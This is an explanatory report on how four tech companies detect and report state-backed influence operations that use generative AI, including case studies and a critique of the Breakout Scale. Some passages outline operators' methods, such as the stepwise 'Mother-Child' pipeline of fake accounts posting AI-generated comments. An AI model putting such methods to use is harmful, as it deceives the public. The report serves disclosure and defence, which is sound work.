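# How Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Google report on state use of AI in influence operations

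## The four companies' reports and what each can see

An influence operation is a deceptive, coordinated attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run some of these operations themselves and hire contractors for others. Operators typically use fake social media accounts, imitation news sites and invented experts. Since about 2023, they have used generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, for a growing share of the work. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Google, all American companies, regularly publish reports on the operations they find. Investigators at each company look for operations that involve its own products, shut down what they can and write up some of the cases.

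To count as an influence operation, a campaign must hide who is behind it. That includes someone posing as a nurse to post accurate news on a foreign government's behalf, but not a state broadcaster arguing its government's case under its own name. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as networks that work together to mislead people with false identities, whatever they post. This definition covers domestic operations, so Meta's cases include networks that a government aimed at its own citizens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations by their purpose, as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or influence political outcomes by people who conceal who they are or what they intend.

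### Use, output, reach and effect

People often conflate four claims about AI in these operations: that the operators used AI, that they produced a lot of material, that the material reached many real people, and that it changed what those people thought. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next.

The use of AI is the easiest finding to establish and the least informative. Meta counts a network as using AI whether its operators generated one profile photo or automated all of their content production.

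An influence operation can produce a lot of content and reach almost no one. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation known for imitating news sites, submits large numbers of ads to Meta's platforms, but Meta reports that its automated systems typically block them before anyone sees them. Follower counts can also mislead, because a follower may be another fake account or a person who scrolls past. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts that had about 41,000 followers, yet Meta found negligible engagement from authentic communities. A different Iranian network, which Meta exposed in August 2026, had about 79,400 followers. Meta rated its reach "moderate", and a spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026),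 but neither description included a count of views.

Effects on opinion are even harder to measure. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, wrote that nobody could evaluate the impact of influence operations with much precision, and that most of what researchers knew came from social media companies' data. The operators have the same trouble. One Russian network that Meta removed in 2026 promoted flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans while sending out surveys to learn whether Americans viewed him positively. The four companies publish no comparable polling of the audiences they are trying to protect, so they usually use "impact" to mean reach.

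### The teams and their series

Microsoft's team, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), tracks state influence campaigns and the malicious use of AI. It is best known for a series of reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese activity before the 2024 US election, and has also written about the Paris Olympics and the war between Israel and Hamas. Microsoft also covers influence operations in its Digital Defense Report, a yearly survey of cyber threats.

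OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began this reporting later. Its first report devoted to influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), described five operations: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. OpenAI has published updates every few months since then, usually as case studies that also cover scams and hacking, and sometimes as a short report on a single campaign.

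Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the longest record. It lists reports going back to September 2017, at first one announcement per takedown, then monthly summaries, then a quarterly adversarial threat report from 2022. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to half-yearly reports from 2026, citing heavier regulatory reporting duties such as those under the EU's Digital Services Act. The new reports' titles don't match the periods they cover. The "first half 2026" report came out in March, and its influence cases are networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. The "second half" report came out in August and deals mainly with the first half of the year. Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts, which it does not promise for scams or other harms. Its reports are therefore the closest thing to a full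 count of influence networks, though they cover only those Meta caught.

Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) publishes bulletins that list takedowns, chiefly of YouTube channels, and give the number removed, a country and a line or so on the subject matter. Mandiant, a security firm that Google bought in 2022, publishes longer research based on its investigations for clients. Google has since merged the two into the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), whose AI Threat Tracker is the series most relevant here. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* describes one edition of the Tracker as covering misuse of Gemini, Google's own AI model, and of other companies' tools.

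### Prompts, accounts and break-ins

OpenAI can see how operators prepare their work, because it can examine what they ask ChatGPT for and what the model returns. These records show intent, and sometimes much more than the operators meant to reveal. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts whose users produced social media content, asked for code to automate logins across several platforms, and had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed how they thought about staying hidden. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement likewise asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. A social media platform would not have come across these documents. But people write such documents for their bosses, so any successes described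 in them need checking against other sources.

Once the text leaves ChatGPT, OpenAI is in much the same position as an outside researcher. It has to search public sites for matching posts, and it admitted in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute its models' output. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI traces one edited image of a data center to a probably fake account on X. This links the prompt to a real post but does not show how many people saw it.

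Google holds the same kind of record for Gemini. Neither company can see what an operator does on a rival's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different models at different points in their work. Operators are even harder to track when they use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because no company holds a log of the prompts. An operator who used only such models would never appear in OpenAI's data. The sample therefore leans toward operators who were willing to use an American company's product and careless enough for its investigators to catch them.

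Meta can see the accounts, who follows them, how they connect to each other and what the operators paid for ads. One Russian network posed as a think tank based in Israel but spent about $6,400 in an odd mix of dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta concedes that it can see only what happens on its own services. Most of the networks in its 2026 reports also ran their own websites or were active on X, TikTok, Telegram or YouTube, so an operation that looks tiny on Facebook may be large on Telegram.

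Meta also has to infer the use of AI, usually from the finished material. Generated faces and videos often contain traces of AI use. Text contains fewer, and Meta accordingly described the articles on one Pakistani network's website as "likely AI-assisted". OpenAI can identify AI use from its logs, while Meta mostly has to judge from the material itself. Meta does run a chatbot, and its August 2026 report breaks down the hacking-related prompts that a filter flagged there. For influence operations, though, the company relied on behavior, technical indicators and links between accounts.

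Google's YouTube data resembles Meta's. Google can see who uploads videos, which channels are connected and how many views they get. Its bulletins include far less of this information than Meta's case studies do, so readers may learn how many channels Google closed but not whether anyone watched them.

According to Microsoft, MTAC builds on technical signals from the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, the company's team for tracking state hackers, and adds the political context. For example, if a group breaks into a company's email and an unknown "activist" account posts the stolen messages a few weeks later, Microsoft may have seen the break-in through its security products. MTAC can then compare the timing, the stolen files and the servers involved with what the account published, and argue that the same state was behind both. Google has a similar advantage because Mandiant's staff investigate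 break-ins on the victims' own networks. Meta and OpenAI would normally see only the activist account.

MTAC's view is limited because most of the published content sits on platforms that Microsoft does not own. For a fake video on X or Telegram, MTAC can see only the post, the public view count and who shared it, as any outsider can. It cannot look up the account's login history or payments, and it usually cannot use a prompt log to identify the AI tool that made the video.

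Nearly all of these methods miss people who encounter false claims through chatbots, a newer route to audiences. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-generated video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. Someone who reads the claim in a chatbot's answer hasn't seen a post or followed an account, so only the companies that run the chatbots could count these people.

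### The Breakout Scale

Since nobody can easily measure changed minds, analysts often grade operations by how far the material travels. The common yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. It has six categories:

1. The material spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads within one community on several platforms, or among several communities on one platform.
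3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets amplify it.
5. High-profile people such as celebrities or political candidates amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

In an invented example, an operator creates a fake local newspaper and posts a story on Telegram that a town's reservoir is poisoned. The story is in category one while only the channel's existing circle shares it. It moves to category two when the operator copies it to X and Facebook and the same circle passes it around there. It reaches category three when a parents' group on Facebook and some anglers on X pick it up, category four when a regional newspaper covers the rumor, category five when a candidate for governor repeats it at a rally, and category six when the state closes the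 reservoir for tests. AI may have written the original story in seconds, but it had no obvious part in the move from category three to four, which depended on an editor.

Nimmo's scale appeals to analysts because they can apply it immediately, from public evidence, without measuring changes in the targets' behavior. OpenAI used it in May 2024 and placed none of the five operations it reported above category two. OpenAI described that category as activity on several platforms with no breakout into authentic communities, a narrower definition than Nimmo's.

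Under Nimmo's wording, a call for violence puts an operation in category six, the highest, even if hardly anyone reads it, so a six does not always mean wide spread. A more serious problem is that the scale is built around operators who want an audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it fits operations seeking virality but fails for those that do not need wide exposure, such as an influence-for-hire service that the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025. Anthropic thought such operations called for new measures centered on building relationships and joining communities. A fake persona who spends a year befriending forty activists could do real damage while the operation stays in category one. Keeping up such conversations takes less labor with AI, so a low score in 2026 is probably less reassuring than the same score was in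 2024.

### How independent the four accounts are

Microsoft and OpenAI are not fully independent sources. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, following OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The two companies have also investigated threats together. In February 2024 they published a joint disclosure about five hacking groups, linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already tracking the groups, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The groups mostly wanted help with research, translation and code, so the disclosure concerned hacking more than influence operations, but it shows how closely the two companies' teams can work.

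Competing companies also share tips. The network with the quetzales was promoting the "International Burke Institute", a fabricated think tank. OpenAI announced on August 25, 2026 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind the campaign, and two days later Meta published its own case, crediting information from OpenAI. In the March report, Meta passed its findings on a Russian network to OpenAI, which then found the same people on its own service. Two reports based on a shared lead should not be counted as separate discoveries, but they are stronger evidence than one report because each company checked the lead against records that the other does not have. Tips may also slightly raise the share of AI-using networks in Meta's reports, since a lead from an AI company will nearly always concern a network that uses AI. Meta credits OpenAI for only one of the nine additional case studies in its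 August report, so the effect there is probably small.

Staff also move between the companies. Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale, was global lead of threat intelligence at Meta before becoming a principal investigator at OpenAI, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). Earlier, Nimmo led investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks. When the scale appeared, Brookings disclosed that Nimmo had received access to Facebook data during wider research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave the institute general funding. These ties mean that the companies share habits of thought and a scale for measuring operations, and that one team could easily have the same blind spots as another. They don't suggest that anyone slanted a finding.

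The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI and Google sell the tools that operators misuse, and Meta sells the ads they use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes China-linked accounts that criticized data center construction and spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's account may be accurate, but the company is a party to that debate and chose which cases to publish.

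Outsiders can check only part of this. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, writes that reports from technology firms and independent monitors offer "a glimpse" of changing foreign tactics. These reports had become more important by October 2026 because the US administration had dismantled or reorganized offices that tracked foreign influence, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*. States and companies were also getting less federal help before the midterm elections.

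## Microsoft's account of state use of AI

In 2023 and 2024, MTAC's analysts repeatedly found that state operators were using generative AI but gaining little from it. By 2025, they were describing a steep rise in AI-made material and a new kind of operator that relies mainly on AI. Much of the difference between these accounts arises because Microsoft shifted from reporting how audiences reacted to reporting how much the operators produced.

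### Hawaii, Taiwan and a hijacked broadcast

Spamouflage, a long-running, high-volume pro-China operation that MTAC then called Storm-1376, was one of the most prolific users of AI that MTAC tracked. After wildfires in Hawaii in August 2023, the group claimed that the US government had started them to test a "weather weapon". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Using AI-Generated Content to Sow Division in US, Microsoft Finds*, the group illustrated the posts with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and homes, and published the text in at least 31 languages. It also used AI-made memes to attack Japan's release of treated radioactive wastewater into the Pacific.

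The group then turned to Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. It published videos in which AI-generated news anchors read scripts about Taiwanese officials, made with commercial technology including CapCut, a video editor from the Chinese company ByteDance. It also spread AI-made memes about William Lai, who went on to win. On election day it posted a recording, which MTAC suspected was AI-generated, of the businessman Terry Gou apparently endorsing another candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it.

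MTAC said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. It judged that the impact of such content in swaying audiences "remains low", but warned that China's experiments "may prove effective down the line". MTAC presumably judged impact from visible reactions such as views and shares.

Iran's best-known early case dates from December 2023, when Cotton Sandstorm, a hacking group backed by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, interrupted streaming television services with a fake news report about the war in Gaza. The newsreader was apparently AI-generated. The disruption reached viewers in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada, and MTAC called it the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI was central to the message. The operation reached its audience through the hack, however, so a human newsreader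 would have reached the same viewers.

### The April 2024 assessment

Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), the second MTAC report on that election, sets out MTAC's general view of AI. It describes a process that MTAC developed with the company's responsible AI, democracy and AI research teams. Staff identify suspected cases of state operators using generative AI, sort them by priority and analyze them. They log the incidents by type of manipulation, from slight edits to complete fabrications.

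MTAC reported that Russia, Iran and China had all used generative AI to make content since the summer of 2023. This content had rarely reached many people on social media, and MTAC had seen it deceive people in only a few cases. The most feared outcome, polished fake videos that fool or confuse the public on a large scale, had not happened.

Simple forgeries, in which a false story carries the logo of a real news organization, are a standard Russian technique. They drew several times as many views and shares as any fully synthetic video that MTAC had assessed. MTAC did not give view counts for this comparison or say how many cases it had logged.

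According to MTAC, light edits of real material were more convincing and cheaper to make than wholly artificial videos. People had quickly debunked fake videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky because almost everything in them was fabricated. A few seconds of AI-generated speech over genuine footage gives viewers much less fabricated material to notice.

Fake audio had more effect than fake video. Operators can more easily find voice recordings to train on, and they need less computing power to make a believable voice. A sound clip also lacks the visual clues that help people spot a fake. MTAC's example was a recording supposedly of the politician Michal Šimečka talking to the journalist Monika Tódová, which circulated before an election in Slovakia.

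The setting also affects how easily a fake deceives people. On a public feed, somebody usually notices an odd shadow or recognizes the old footage the fake was made from and tells everyone else, whereas someone who gets a phone call or a direct message has to judge it alone. People are also easier to deceive when they are frightened or when news is breaking and nobody has confirmed the facts, as during the Hawaii fires. They are worse at spotting fakes of people they don't know well. American voters had seen hundreds of videos of the presidential candidates but perhaps none of their local election officials, so MTAC thought a fake of a local official might be the greater risk.

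These explanations are plausible, but they are judgments from a log of cases, and MTAC published nothing that separates the effect of one factor from another. Audio and private settings are especially hard to separate, since MTAC thought audio did well largely because people heard it in private. MTAC also cannot check this by reading private messages on other companies' services. The log is also subject to selection bias, because a fake that fooled everyone, including analysts, would never be recorded as AI.

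MTAC warned that its assessment could soon be out of date. It wrote that any sophisticated deepfake that appeared in November would probably be made with a tool that had not yet reached the market.

### Back to staged videos

Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (August 2024) reports that nearly all the groups MTAC followed had tried to use AI content in their operations, but that many had since gone back to older methods. They made simple edits, falsely described real material and put trusted logos on false claims. A Russian group had repeatedly used generative AI against the Paris Olympics "to little effect", and MTAC's two new AI cases, one Russian and one Chinese, had limited impact or none.

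MTAC's director, Clint Watts, gave a similar account at a security conference that September. According to The Washington Times (2024), Watts said the team had logged hundreds of instances of AI use by Russia, Iran and China over 14 months, and that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds".

Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), MTAC's last report before the vote, concluded that traditional, cruder techniques had so far had much more impact and reach than AI. It compared two Russian videos about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. One used AI-generated audio to make Harris appear to say that Donald Trump would not "even die with dignity", a crass reference to the attempts on Trump's life. It got tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it. MTAC mentioned no use of AI in the other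 video, which a Russian group it calls Storm-1516 staged to blame Harris for an invented hit-and-run accident. That video received millions of impressions across social media.

Storm-1516's strength is in how it distributes its stories. Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* breaks the usual method into three stages:

1. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist makes a claim on a video channel that the group has set up for the purpose.
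2. Websites that seem unconnected, but that the group or its allies run, report on the video.
3. Russian officials, Russians living abroad and sympathizers pass the coverage on.

Americans who repost the story probably do not know where it started. MTAC found the group's videos scripted and unconvincing on their own, but the group was good at building a shallow trail of apparent evidence around a sensational claim. AI could replace the actor in the first stage, but it would not by itself supply the websites or the people who pass the story on.

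The comparison of the two Harris videos is therefore a weaker test of AI than it looks. Different people may have made and promoted them, and the claims differed. One figure counts impressions and the other views, although the gap is probably too wide for that to explain it. Another Russian group, Storm-1679, provides a slightly better comparison because its technique stayed the same. It had long used Russian-language Telegram channels to post videos imitating respected news outlets. When it moved to X in September 2024, engagement rose. It turned its attention to Harris and the US election at the same time, so the move may not explain the whole increase, but the case suggests that where a video is posted and what it is about can matter a lot even when the production method does not change.

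In October 2024, a smear video about Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, got nearly 5 million views on X in less than 24 hours. MTAC had moderate confidence that Storm-1516 was responsible and saw signs of manipulation, but other researchers were unsure what kind of manipulation it was or how much there had been. If AI played a large part, the video would be a serious exception to MTAC's pattern. MTAC still expected AI to remain a small part of the deceptive material that voters would see in the final two weeks.

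### The count of AI content in 2025

A year later, Microsoft (2025) took quite a different tone, writing in its October 2025 Digital Defense Report that AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" in the previous six months. The report included a chart of the rise since January 2023. AP's *Microsoft* (2025) put the total for July 2025 at more than 200 instances of AI-made fake content, over twice the number in July 2024 and over ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, gave the same total but put it at more than four times the July 2024 figure.

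Microsoft's chart has a scale from 0 to 250 but no printed figures for individual months, so it doesn't fully resolve the difference between the two press accounts. The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since anything that has quadrupled has also doubled. If July 2025 was only a little above 200, Zhou's version puts July 2024 at about 50 or fewer, while AP's would allow nearly 100. Zhou also dates the tenfold rise from July 2023, which would put that month at roughly 20 or fewer. These limits are calculated from the press reports and are not totals published by Microsoft.

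The monthly count in the log very likely rose. If Watts's "hundreds" over 14 months meant 300, for example, the average was about 21 a month, roughly a tenth of the July 2025 total. The comparison holds only if MTAC was counting the same thing in both years, which is uncertain.

The chart counts "assessed AI content samples" from state adversary groups by the date they were posted. Counting an item therefore requires two judgments, that AI was involved and that a state group was behind it. Microsoft does not explain there how it separates one sample from the next. If Storm-1376 had posted a single AI-generated picture with captions in 31 languages, it might have counted as one sample or as 31. The samples are not cyberattacks, although AP's headline was about AI and cyberattacks on the United States.

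Better detection could explain part of the increase. MTAC was still building its process for assessing AI content in early 2024, and a team that searches harder or can attribute more accounts will find more samples even if the operators change nothing. Other factors would make the increase look smaller than it was. AI images and voices became more realistic between 2023 and 2025, so analysts probably missed a larger share of them. MTAC also sorts samples by posting date and can add old items to past months when it discovers them, so the latest months would tend to be undercounted. Nobody outside Microsoft can separate these effects without knowing how many analysts were searching or how much material they checked each month. Still, the rise was tenfold and the tools became cheap and common, so greater use by the operators is likely to account for a good part of it.

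The count also isn't compared with the total amount of material the groups posted, so it could have risen because they posted more of everything, with no change in AI's share. Nor does it measure reach, since a video that nobody watched counts the same as one with 5 million views. MTAC's 2024 finding that AI content rarely spreads widely could be true of all 200 samples.

Microsoft scores impact separately, from 0 to 10, but the score combines the potential stakes of the content, its reach, and how long it persists across platforms and audiences. A fake announcement of a nuclear accident might score highly because of its stakes even if few people saw it. The report plots average scores for China, Iran and Russia in two half-year periods but does not show reach on its own, so readers cannot tell from the chart whether AI content reached more people in 2025 than in 2024.

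The accompanying text goes beyond these figures, describing digital copies of trusted news anchors, cloned voices and attempts to plant misleading material in the data that AI models learn from. It also introduces the term "AI-first actors" for those who prefer AI content to older methods. MTAC says these actors have moved from "spectacle to saturation", meaning that they no longer depend on one striking fake but publish so much synthetic material that audiences stop reacting and detection systems cannot keep up. Some seem to work semi-independently, repeating a state's messages without clearly belonging to it.

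This would explain how AI could become more useful to operators without any single item succeeding. It also seems inconsistent with the count of 200 samples in a month, which is small for all the states that Microsoft tracks. The Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts that Meta removed could have passed that number by posting once from each account. Either each sample represents many more posts, or the saturation was still limited to a few operators. Microsoft also wrote that AI had made influence operations "more effective", but offered no audience figures there to support it. Microsoft's summary of the same report, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, says operators use AI to make their efforts more advanced, scalable and targeted, which again describes the work rather than its results.

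### The 2026 report

Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) came out on October 1, 2026, and covers the year to the end of June. Its contents list has no separate entry for influence operations, whereas the 2025 edition listed a page on how states abuse AI in them. The new list is much less detailed, so the report may still cover the subject, possibly in its chapter on "nation-state and geopolitical threats".

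Microsoft's summaries concentrate on cyberattacks. In a digest for security managers that November, Microsoft (2026) led with how fast attackers exploit software flaws, how much of an attack AI can now run without people, and how attackers target AI systems. Its remark that volumes of "AI-orchestrated activity remain low" concerns break-ins, not propaganda. The key figures on the report's web page cover data theft, phishing and email impersonation. They don't include a count of AI content from state groups, but the selection is short, so the full report may still update the 2025 chart. An update would be useful because July 2025 is a single month and could have been a brief spike or the start of a higher level.

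In the report's main takeaways, Microsoft (2026) warns that AI-generated material "erodes confidence in digital communications". As real and synthetic content become harder to tell apart, people may become both easier to manipulate and less willing to believe legitimate sources. The company recommends verifying messages explicitly instead of trusting them by default.

This harm is broader than the one MTAC looked for in 2024, when it asked whether particular fakes had fooled particular audiences. A public that doubts genuine recordings has suffered some damage even if no fake went viral. The warning also weakens part of MTAC's earlier reassurance. Crowds caught deepfakes in 2024 partly because the flaws were visible, and this gets harder as those flaws disappear. Viewers can still find the original footage or ask who posted a clip first, but both take longer than spotting a flaw. The takeaways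 name no state operation and give no audience figures, so they support a general concern about trust more than a finding that state-made fakes now reach more people.

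## How much AI has helped, according to OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI, Meta and Google, like Microsoft, now describe AI as a routine part of influence operations. All three report that it makes the operators' work faster or easier, but none has shown that it brings the operations larger audiences.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI provides the clearest record of reach because it rates many of the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale. In May 2024, it put all five operations it reported in the scale's two lowest categories and wrote that its services did not appear to have meaningfully increased their audiences.

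By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including some run by hackers and scammers. It repeatedly found them adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. One Chinese influence network asked ChatGPT to find niche forums and list common Tibetan names, much as it might have used a search engine. OpenAI judged that this gave the operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

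A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News had one of the more complex workflows. In the most elaborate cases, its operators generated a video script in Russian and split it into two-sentence pieces. They asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt, apparently for another company's video generator, and then to translate the whole script into French. Some of the videos praised Russia's role in Africa.

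The audiences were small. A YouTube channel and a TikTok channel with an AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. The operation's main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers.

OpenAI had put Stop News in category three a year earlier, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to category two, so misreading one piece of evidence can change an operation's rating.

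The 2026 ratings varied just as much. In June, OpenAI put Chinese activity against US technology policy in category one because most of the posts drew little or no engagement. In August, it put the Russian network behind the fake think tank at the lower end of category three. The network's typical social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Russian network got the higher rating even though it relied on AI for only part of its work. ChatGPT supplied promotional posts and channel logos, but not the articles on the think tank's website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled there, 34 were copied from elsewhere.

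### Meta's three trends

Meta's description of AI has changed more than OpenAI's. In August 2024, Meta said that generative AI had given influence operators only "incremental" gains in productivity and content production. In the August edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta described AI content as "a near-standard component" of their methods and identified some use of AI in every influence network in the report. Two of the nine additional case studies do not mention what the AI produced, so readers cannot tell whether those operators generated a few profile photos or much more.

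The first of three trends Meta describes is the "full-stack synthetic persona", an invented person whose whole online presence comes from AI. Generated profile photos are the oldest and most common use of AI in these operations. Operators now also generate a biography, videos of the same face talking to the camera, and articles or graphics for the persona to share. Someone who doubts the photo and checks the rest of the profile will find material that makes the person seem real.

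The network behind the think tank created personas posing as analysts, journalists and former government employees in this way. Another Russian network, which tried to influence Armenia's June 2026 election, used a persona called Ani, probably AI-generated, who was supposedly 25 and split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The faces in the network's videos matched those in its profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken considerable manual work.

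The second trend is automation. Meta's main example is a commercial operation based in Israel, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The operators set up main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organizations or activists.
2. They added clusters of simpler fake accounts under the control of software.
3. The software used an AI company's programming interface to produce large numbers of comments that fit the main accounts' posts.
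4. The fake accounts published these comments, which made the posts look popular and might lead Meta's systems to show them to more real people.

The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Of the three trends, it is the most directly connected to reach, because it uses AI to distribute content as well as produce it. Meta does not report how many extra people saw the posts as a result. It says that human, technical and organizational bottlenecks still prevent full automation, and that it has not yet seen extensive use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

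The third trend is that AI video has become good enough for operators to use routinely. Networks linked to Russia and Iran, and firms for hire, made talking-head clips, animations and video ads. Meta could still use forensic analysis to identify most of the AI videos it reviewed, but concluded from their number and variety that operators found them useful. In 2024, MTAC had seen many groups try AI and go back to simple edits. The wider use of AI video in 2026 suggests that the tools now suit operators' work better, though it does not show that audiences respond to the videos.

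### Detection by behavior

Meta says its behavioral methods still catch networks that use AI. AI can make a fake persona more convincing, but the operators still have to register accounts, log in, coordinate posts and pay for ads. One Russian network revealed itself partly by renaming several dormant Pages at the same time, just before it began a campaign about Hungary's election. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used AI to write unique articles for its websites, but some of its accounts posted identical messages within a very short time.

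The operators are adapting to this kind of detection. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan assigned separate staff and devices to each of its media brands and kept accounts in reserve in case Meta removed the others.

Meta's evidence for its method comes only from networks that it caught, so a network that used AI to behave like unconnected, ordinary users would not appear in the report. Meta also began looking into the think tank network after a tip from OpenAI, rather than from its own behavioral signals. Meta expects the defenders' advantage to be "real, but likely not indefinite".

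### Followers and advertising

The nine case studies show that little can be inferred about a network's reach from its use of AI. The table lists Meta's approximate figures for each network, with a dash where Meta gave none.

| Origin and main target | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France and Spain; France and African countries | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
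| Israel; several countries | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Iran; African countries | 12,800 | 4,200 | – |
| Russia; Hungary | 15,200 | – | $1,400 |
| Russia; Western audiences, through the fake think tank | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the US | – | 500 | – |
| Russia; Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | – | $27,600 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 23,600 | 77,200 | – |
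| Iran; the US | – | 79,400 | – |

The think tank network, which used AI heavily for synthetic personas, spent $6,400 on ads and had at most about 400 followers, or at least $16 per follower. The Israeli operation, which used AI heavily for automated comments, spent $100 and had at least 248,000 followers, or about 0.04 cents per follower. On these figures alone, automated comments would seem to be about 40,000 times as cost-effective as synthetic personas.

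That conclusion would be wrong for several reasons. Besides ads, the Israeli operation had to pay for staff, software and accounts. Some of its followers may have been fake. Even if all 1,044 Instagram accounts that Meta removed were followers, they would make up less than half a percent of the 248,000, but operators can also buy followers from other account farms. The two networks also differed in their topics, languages and target countries.

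Above all, there is no network without AI to compare the networks that used it with. The network run from France and Spain, which Meta linked to Russian individuals, had the largest Page following. It ran patriotic ads without political content to build a real audience, then put political posts in that audience's feeds. Meta's case study does not mention AI in connection with this tactic, which might have worked just as well without AI.

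### Google's "industrial scale"

In January 2025, Google reported that Gemini was making state-backed groups more productive, but that they had not yet developed novel capabilities with it. Influence operators used it for research, writing and translation, and to look for ways to reach more people. Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of this use. That figure may overstate Iran's share of influence operations, since Russian and Chinese operators may have preferred other models. In February 2026, Google reported that it had still seen no breakthrough.

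In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used much stronger language, describing adversaries' shift to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. Most of its evidence concerned hacking. Criminals had probably used AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, a piece of Android malware used Gemini to operate victims' phones, and hackers were using automated tools to open AI accounts in bulk.

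Google's findings on influence operations had changed much less. Operators were using AI for common tasks such as research, content creation and adapting material to local audiences, and "none of these attempts have created breakthrough capabilities". Google had not found the resulting content in public, so it could not assess the content's reach.

Google saw some progress among operators, who seemed to be getting better at building software for their own workflows and were using more AI-generated narration. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload took a genuine news video and added a montage with a voice that closely matched the journalist's and was probably cloned. The campaign had long made videos that imitated news organizations, so AI improved a technique it already used.

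The report's opening summary cites this campaign as an example of deepfakes produced "at scale", but the detailed account does not include the number of videos or viewers. The title of a later edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, could also mislead, because the autonomous systems Google described in May were hacking tools.

### Agreement among the four companies

All four companies agree that AI makes production faster, cheaper or easier, and none has published evidence that it gives operators larger audiences. Microsoft comes closest to claiming such a gain when it says, without evidence, that AI has made operations "more effective".

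The companies can use prompts and finished material to document what operations produce with AI, but they publish much less evidence about reach, mostly view and follower counts for individual operations. AI could therefore have moderately increased reach without any of the companies detecting it.

### A Russian site before and after AI

Researchers can get around the lack of a comparison by following a single operation as it adopts AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) did this for DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. They collected a nearly complete record of its posts and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

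Until September 20, the site copied articles from a few outlets, mainly RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and made only small edits. It then began using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a particular slant. The researchers could date the change because the articles no longer matched their sources word for word, and because the site accidentally published notes from the AI, including one in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was listed as the author.

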